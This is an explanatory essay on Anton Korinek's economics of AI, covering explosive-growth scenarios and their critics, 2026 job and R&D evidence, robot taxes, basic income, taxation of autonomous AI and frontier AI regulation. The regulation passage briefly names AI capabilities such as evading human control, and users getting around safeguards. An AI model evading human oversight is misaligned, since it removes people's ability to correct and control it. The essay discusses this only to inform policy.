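Economists disagree most about how well automated tasks can make up for human ones, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a research project and raises output on them 10,000-fold, while the other half cannot speed up. If the elasticity is 0.5, the project's output can at most double. If it is one, as in Davidson and colleagues' basic calculation, the project's output rises a hundredfold.

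In the 2030 model, physical tasks such as laboratory work still hold research back. The model also omits some of the feedback between research and automation, in which each leads to more of the other. A one-time increase in research effort eventually raises the level of technology but does not permanently raise its growth rate, and four years is too short for much of the gain to appear. Korinek and colleagues say their model cannot generate a singularity and that its estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. More than one outside reviewer told them they might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

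The small number in one paper is compatible with the large number in the other because the 2030 model excludes the strongest feedback by design and the six-year simulation excludes the bottlenecks. Korinek has not yet published a forecast that includes both at realistic strength.

*Machines of Mind* (2023), which Korinek wrote with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson, predicted a productivity boom but no singularity. That forecast looked optimistic in 2023, but Korinek and colleagues now place it close to their middle scenario, "substantial", among forecasts of roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

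### The case for slower growth

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects far less. He multiplies the share of jobs AI is likely to affect by the fraction of their tasks it could perform and by the productivity gain per task. To illustrate with invented numbers, if AI affects 20 percent of jobs, can do a quarter of the tasks in those jobs and raises productivity in those tasks by 14 percent, the total gain is 0.7 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 0.07 percentage points a year, the same as Acemoglu's result.

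The method makes each assumption easy to check, and it shows why impressive demonstrations may have little effect on national statistics. But it takes AI's abilities as given. In the Phillips and Korinek episode, Korinek calls the estimate reasonable for the AI of 2024 but says it leaves out later progress and the feedback from AI to AI research. Since AI can now do much more than it could in 2024, the original figure is probably too low, though the multiplication would still work with updated inputs.

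Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2030 scenarios, has a different objection, which holds even if AI becomes powerful. Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that a chain of tasks is limited by its weakest links. As AI work becomes plentiful and cheap, more of it adds less and less to output. Computers do arithmetic for almost nothing, for example, and another trillion sums would make hardly anyone richer.

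Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset the falling value of those it already does. This is the main point of dispute, and evidence from past automation can't resolve it because no earlier technology could take over the remaining tasks in research itself.

Other skeptics accept that AI will improve explosively but doubt that the economy can grow as quickly. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They expect AI to affect output with long and variable lags. Their baseline is close to the substantial scenario, in which the economy grows at twice its normal rate. So the disagreement is over the extreme scenario, which some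 of the paper's reviewers also thought was better read as a thought experiment.

### The evidence in 2026

The first part of the research loop already shows signs of working. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Patel (2026) cites the assessment in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* to argue that AI may match the best human researchers within a couple of years.

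METR's estimate is stronger evidence than a company's own statements, but outsiders can't fully check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A loop below the explosive threshold could also produce a doubling of speed. Progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence about the laboratory work and slow adoption that the skeptics stress.

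The evidence on jobs is mixed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes.

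These results fit the modest scenario, but they also fit the early years of the extreme one, because almost all the divergence between the three scenarios comes after 2027.

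## What he proposes on jobs, taxes, market power and AI safety

The evidence doesn't yet show which of these scenarios the economy is following, and Korinek has proposals for more than one of them. While workers still earn most of the income, he wants governments to encourage technologies that raise pay. If labor loses most of its value, he wants governments to distribute income in other ways.

### Steering technology

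Economists usually advise governments to let firms choose whatever technology produces the most, then share the gains through taxes and transfers. But *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* showed that workers may go uncompensated if this redistribution costs too much. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue that governments should in that case also favor technologies that raise the incomes of workers, especially the poorest, an approach they call steering.

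Suppose taxing machine owners wastes 20 cents of every dollar, perhaps because they invest less. An innovation gives the owners $100 and costs low-paid workers $90. Output rises by $10, so firms adopt it. But the government would have to take $112.50 from the owners to give the workers back their $90. That is more than the owners gained, so the government would do better to discourage the innovation.

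The general rule, in an earlier version of the paper by Korinek and Stiglitz (2025), is to push a technology A only to the point where

F_A = Σ Γ′(T_i) × (extra income that A brings person i).

F_A is the output that a little more of A would add, and Γ′(T_i) is the waste from taxing person i by one more dollar. If taxes waste nothing, the right side is zero and the government wants the same technology as the firms do. If taxing the rich is wasteful, a technology that mainly enriches them has to add more output to be worthwhile.

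Korinek and Stiglitz apply this to a robot tax. In their example, robots replace workers perfectly and each costs a fixed amount to run. No firm pays a worker more than a robot costs, so the tax raises wages by its full amount as long as firms still use robots. The table applies their formula to invented numbers: 100 workers, 100 units of capital, and output equal to the square root of capital times the combined number of workers and robots. Workers receive the tax revenue.

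| Cost of a robot | Tax per robot | Workers' pay | Tax revenue | Capital income | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 62.5 | 102.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 45 | 1.2 | 55.6 | 101.7 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 250.0 | 260.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 15 | 50.6 | 166.7 | 232.2 |

When robots are expensive, the tax costs the economy less than 1 percent of its income, and workers gain mostly through higher pay. When robots are cheap, the loss rises to 11 percent, and about nine tenths of workers' gain is tax revenue. The tax then only redistributes income, and does so inefficiently, because taxing the owners of existing capital would raise the same money without discouraging the use of cheap robots.

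The paper's main result describes a similar shift, from steering to redistribution. As machines devalue labor, workers become poorer and each extra dollar of pay matters more to them, so the case for steering grows. But steering works through wages, and it can do little to raise them once labor adds almost nothing to output. Past a critical threshold, the benefits of steering shrink and governments should turn to redistribution instead. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't specify a wage level or date for the switch.

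Other models also support only a temporary robot tax. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, would tax robots until today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, have retired. In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, the best tax for the United States brings small gains, which become negligible as robots get cheaper.

It isn't always obvious which technologies help workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) contrast Google Maps, which let millions of people earn money as drivers, with Waymo's driverless cars, which threaten those jobs. But in a draft by Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), a planner who wants higher wages often prefers innovations that make machines, rather than workers, more productive, because better machines make workers the scarce input when production needs both. They also find in the draft that firms favor technologies that make workers easier to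 replace, even when these are less efficient, because replaceable workers have less bargaining power.

### Can anyone predict what an invention will do to jobs?

To steer technology, a government has to know whether it raises or lowers wages. Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, proposed judging AI systems by how much labor demand they create and how much they displace, including the extra demand that arises as society gets richer. Korinek (2022), in *How innovation affects labor markets*, developed this idea into a method that companies can apply to their own accounting data.

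The method starts with how many workers a firm needs to produce the same output. It then adds the extra sales from lower prices, the effects on suppliers and competitors, and the change in wages when displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere. In Korinek's example, a fast-food chain brings in robots that replace 10 percent of its unskilled workers but need skilled engineers. Unskilled workers lose more than $200 million in total pay, and skilled workers gain more than $100 million.

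In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek suggests that applicants for public research grants could be required to assess how their inventions might affect different kinds of workers. He would also give workers a say in company decisions about technology and lower the taxes on labor, which encourage firms to automate.

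Critics reply that nobody can make these predictions. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* gives the example of the laser, whose inventor was still looking for uses years later. Automatic telephone switches are a harder case for Korinek. They put many female operators out of work, and those who found new jobs often earned less. A government that judged the switches by their effect on operators might have stopped them. But later generations of young women found other work, and the switches led to modern telecommunications. The article instead proposes helping displaced workers move to new jobs, which is useful however AI turns out.

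In *Designing Policy to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Korinek accepts that an innovation's economic effects are hard to predict, because nobody knows the innovation before someone invents it. He and Katya Klinova argue in Brookings' *Unleashing possibilities, ignoring risks* (2023) that this uncertainty is no excuse for never asking who will gain and who will lose, and that even rough predictions could identify the applications that most threaten workers. They also argue that the market isn't neutral, because the American tax code already favors software and automation over labor.

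This is a good argument against ignoring the question, but it doesn't show that the assessments would be accurate. In his memo, Korinek lists ride-hailing platforms such as Uber among the innovations that raise demand for labor, but Uber now also offers rides in driverless Waymo cars in some cities. Assessments are probably more reliable for a finished product than for a research grant. Cutting taxes on labor requires no predictions, since employers decide where to hire, but it costs the government revenue.

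### Income without work

If wages fall too far for steering to help, people will need another source of income. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Megan Juelfs ask how a planner who wants the greatest total well-being would share out work and income. As machines produce more and labor becomes less valuable, the planner gradually phases out work. People who produce little and dislike their jobs stop first, because they give up the least output and gain the most from leisure. Many welfare systems do the reverse by requiring people with low earning power to work for their benefits.

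Korinek and Juelfs would let people keep working for its own sake. They also see a case for subsidizing work if it benefits others, for instance through social ties and political stability, or if people underestimate how much they would miss it. They think society might eventually find better ways to provide these benefits.

The money could come from benefits or from widely shared ownership of capital. In his Bank of England slides, Korinek lists both a universal basic income and "universal basic capital". The memo on steering cites an estimate by Melissa Kearney and Magne Mogstad that paying every American adult $10,000 a year would cost about $2.5 trillion, well over half the federal budget at the time. This would be easier to afford in the much larger economy that AGI might produce.

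Korinek and Klinova propose a "seed" basic income that starts very small and rises automatically if the share of income going to workers falls. If workers continue to prosper, it stays small. Congress could pass it before anyone knows which scenario is coming, while most voters still have wages and the bargaining power that comes with them. But Congress would have to choose the trigger carefully. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the labor share falls sharply, which would raise payments even though workers' total pay hardly changes.

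### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lee Lockwood set out two stages of tax reform. In the first, AI displaces labor, and governments rely mainly on taxing consumption. Consumption taxes still raise money when income comes from capital, because the owners of capital pay them when they spend that income.

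In the second stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it themselves, for example as chips and energy for their own expansion. Human consumption is then too small a part of the economy for taxes on it to fund the government, so governments have to tax the AI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting. Taxing the AI economy heavily today leaves a smaller one to tax later, just as cutting too many trees today leaves fewer to grow. The best tax rate depends on how much people prefer income now to income in the future.

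The second stage assumes an economy that doesn't exist yet. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, study milder possibilities. In their first scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and everyone gains in proportion. After 30 years, federal debt as a share of GDP is 39 percentage points lower than in the official projection. But 30 of those 39 points arise because spending grows more slowly than the economy. If Congress spent the gains on a new basic income, most of the improvement would disappear.

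National taxes also can't reach winners abroad. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021), in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth*, warn that poorer countries may lose most, because their advantage in world markets is abundant labor and natural resources, and AI could reduce demand for both. The profits would go to dominant firms in a few powerful countries, which have no obligation to share them. Korinek and his coauthors propose international tax rules that let each country tax digital transactions within its borders.

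### Why AI may end up with a few firms

In *Digitization and the Macro-Economics of Superstars* (2018), Korinek and Ding Xuan Ng trace the rise of superstar firms to digital products that are expensive to create but cheap to copy, so one producer can serve a whole market. Korinek and Jai Vipra apply similar reasoning to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). A developer pays for chips, data and scarce specialists before it sells anything, but serving one more customer costs little. The same model can also write software, answer legal questions and tutor students, so the developer can spread its costs over many markets.

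So far, competition has been fierce despite these economies of scale. Rivals copy new methods quickly, some developers release their models for anyone to use, and customers can switch easily. Korinek and Vipra worry that one firm could still come to dominate the market if its lead in AI helps it build the next model faster. They also worry about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. A firm that owns both a leading model and applications built on it could shut out competing applications.

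In an earlier paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek proposed that antitrust authorities keep the market open to newcomers and stop a dominant developer from extending its power to the businesses that use its models. They also proposed that regulators set standards for the most capable models, including for safety, privacy and compatibility with other products, because competition may be too weak to ensure good quality. Korinek wrote both papers before he joined Anthropic, one of the firms such rules would cover.

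### Whose goals should AI serve?

Even a competitive market can produce AI that harms people who never chose to use it. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system does what its operator wants, from social alignment, where it also serves society. A social media feed built to keep people watching may succeed and profit its owner while spreading anger and false stories. Better engineering would only make the feed more effective, because the conflict is between the company and the public. Resolving that conflict takes laws or social norms.

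Korinek called for a federal AI agency in a 2021 Brookings essay, *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, written after leaks of internal research from Facebook. He argued that the company's trouble controlling its algorithms was an early, mild version of the problems more powerful AI could cause. The three main proposals before Congress in December 2026 would instead put a regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

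### Regulating frontier AI

The most detailed safety proposal Korinek has co-authored is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which has 24 authors. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous to public safety, such as evading human control or helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Korinek was one of two corresponding authors and helped set the paper's direction, though the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

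Such models are hard to regulate for three reasons. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance improves smoothly as models grow, but particular skills can improve suddenly, and users keep finding new ones after release. Second, developers can't reliably keep a released model from causing harm, because users find ways around the safeguards. Third, models get copied, which keeps the AI market competitive but makes a dangerous model hard to contain. The weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, had spread across the internet within a week.

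Each problem makes the others worse. A developer can't guard against a capability it hasn't discovered, and once a model has spread, nobody can recall it. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that regulation has to start during development. They propose three building blocks:

- **Standards:** experts, companies and civil society agree on safety standards and keep updating them.
- **Registration and reporting:** developers tell regulators what they are building, and the law protects whistleblowers.
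- **Enforcement:** a regulator can fine developers that break the rules, or the government can require a license to release a frontier model and perhaps to develop one.

Under the proposed standards, developers would test each model for dangerous capabilities, test how well they can control it, and let outside experts check the results. The terms of release would depend on the findings. A developer could freely release a model that showed no sign of severe risk, but would have to closely monitor one whose risks were uncertain, perhaps for a year. If a model had both safe and dangerous uses, the developer might check customers' identities or forbid some applications. If a model posed severe risks that the developer couldn't control, the developer would keep it off the market and perhaps delete it. Developers would also run a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, because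 new tools and techniques can make an old model more capable.

Regulators could decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold such as 10^26 operations. A developer knows this number in advance, and anyone who can afford that much computation can probably afford to comply. But as methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less computation, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. The whole approach also depends on frontier models remaining expensive. If millions of people could build one, governments would have to concentrate on defending against misuse.

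Licensing could also protect the leading companies. They can afford lawyers and testing teams that newcomers can't, and regulators may depend on their expertise. The Economic Innovation Group makes a similar argument against steering. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft co-wrote the paper, which does little to ease this concern.

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the danger and would reserve licensing for the riskiest models. In 2023 they thought it could be excessive for the systems then in use. They suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, government support for wide access to low-risk AI, and powers to stop dominant firms from abusing their position. To keep regulators independent, they propose hiring more experts, consulting many interest groups and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry. These measures would help, but a government would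 have to carry them out against the wishes of the companies it relies on for information. Governments therefore need to pair licensing with antitrust policy, as Korinek and Vipra's work also implies.

### Catastrophic risk

In a video that accompanies Cole's 2026 profile, Korinek says that an explosion in machine intelligence could bring a world close to utopia if AI is well aligned with people. Otherwise, he thinks it could lead to disaster on a scale that is hard to imagine. He doesn't say how likely either outcome is.

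In his slides, Korinek recommends that taxes meant to prevent harm, such as AI safety risks, target it as directly as possible. Such a tax would make developers pay for dangers they impose on others, but it couldn't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Korinek and Lockwood's second stage of taxation also depends on safety, because a government can tax autonomous AI systems only while people still control them.
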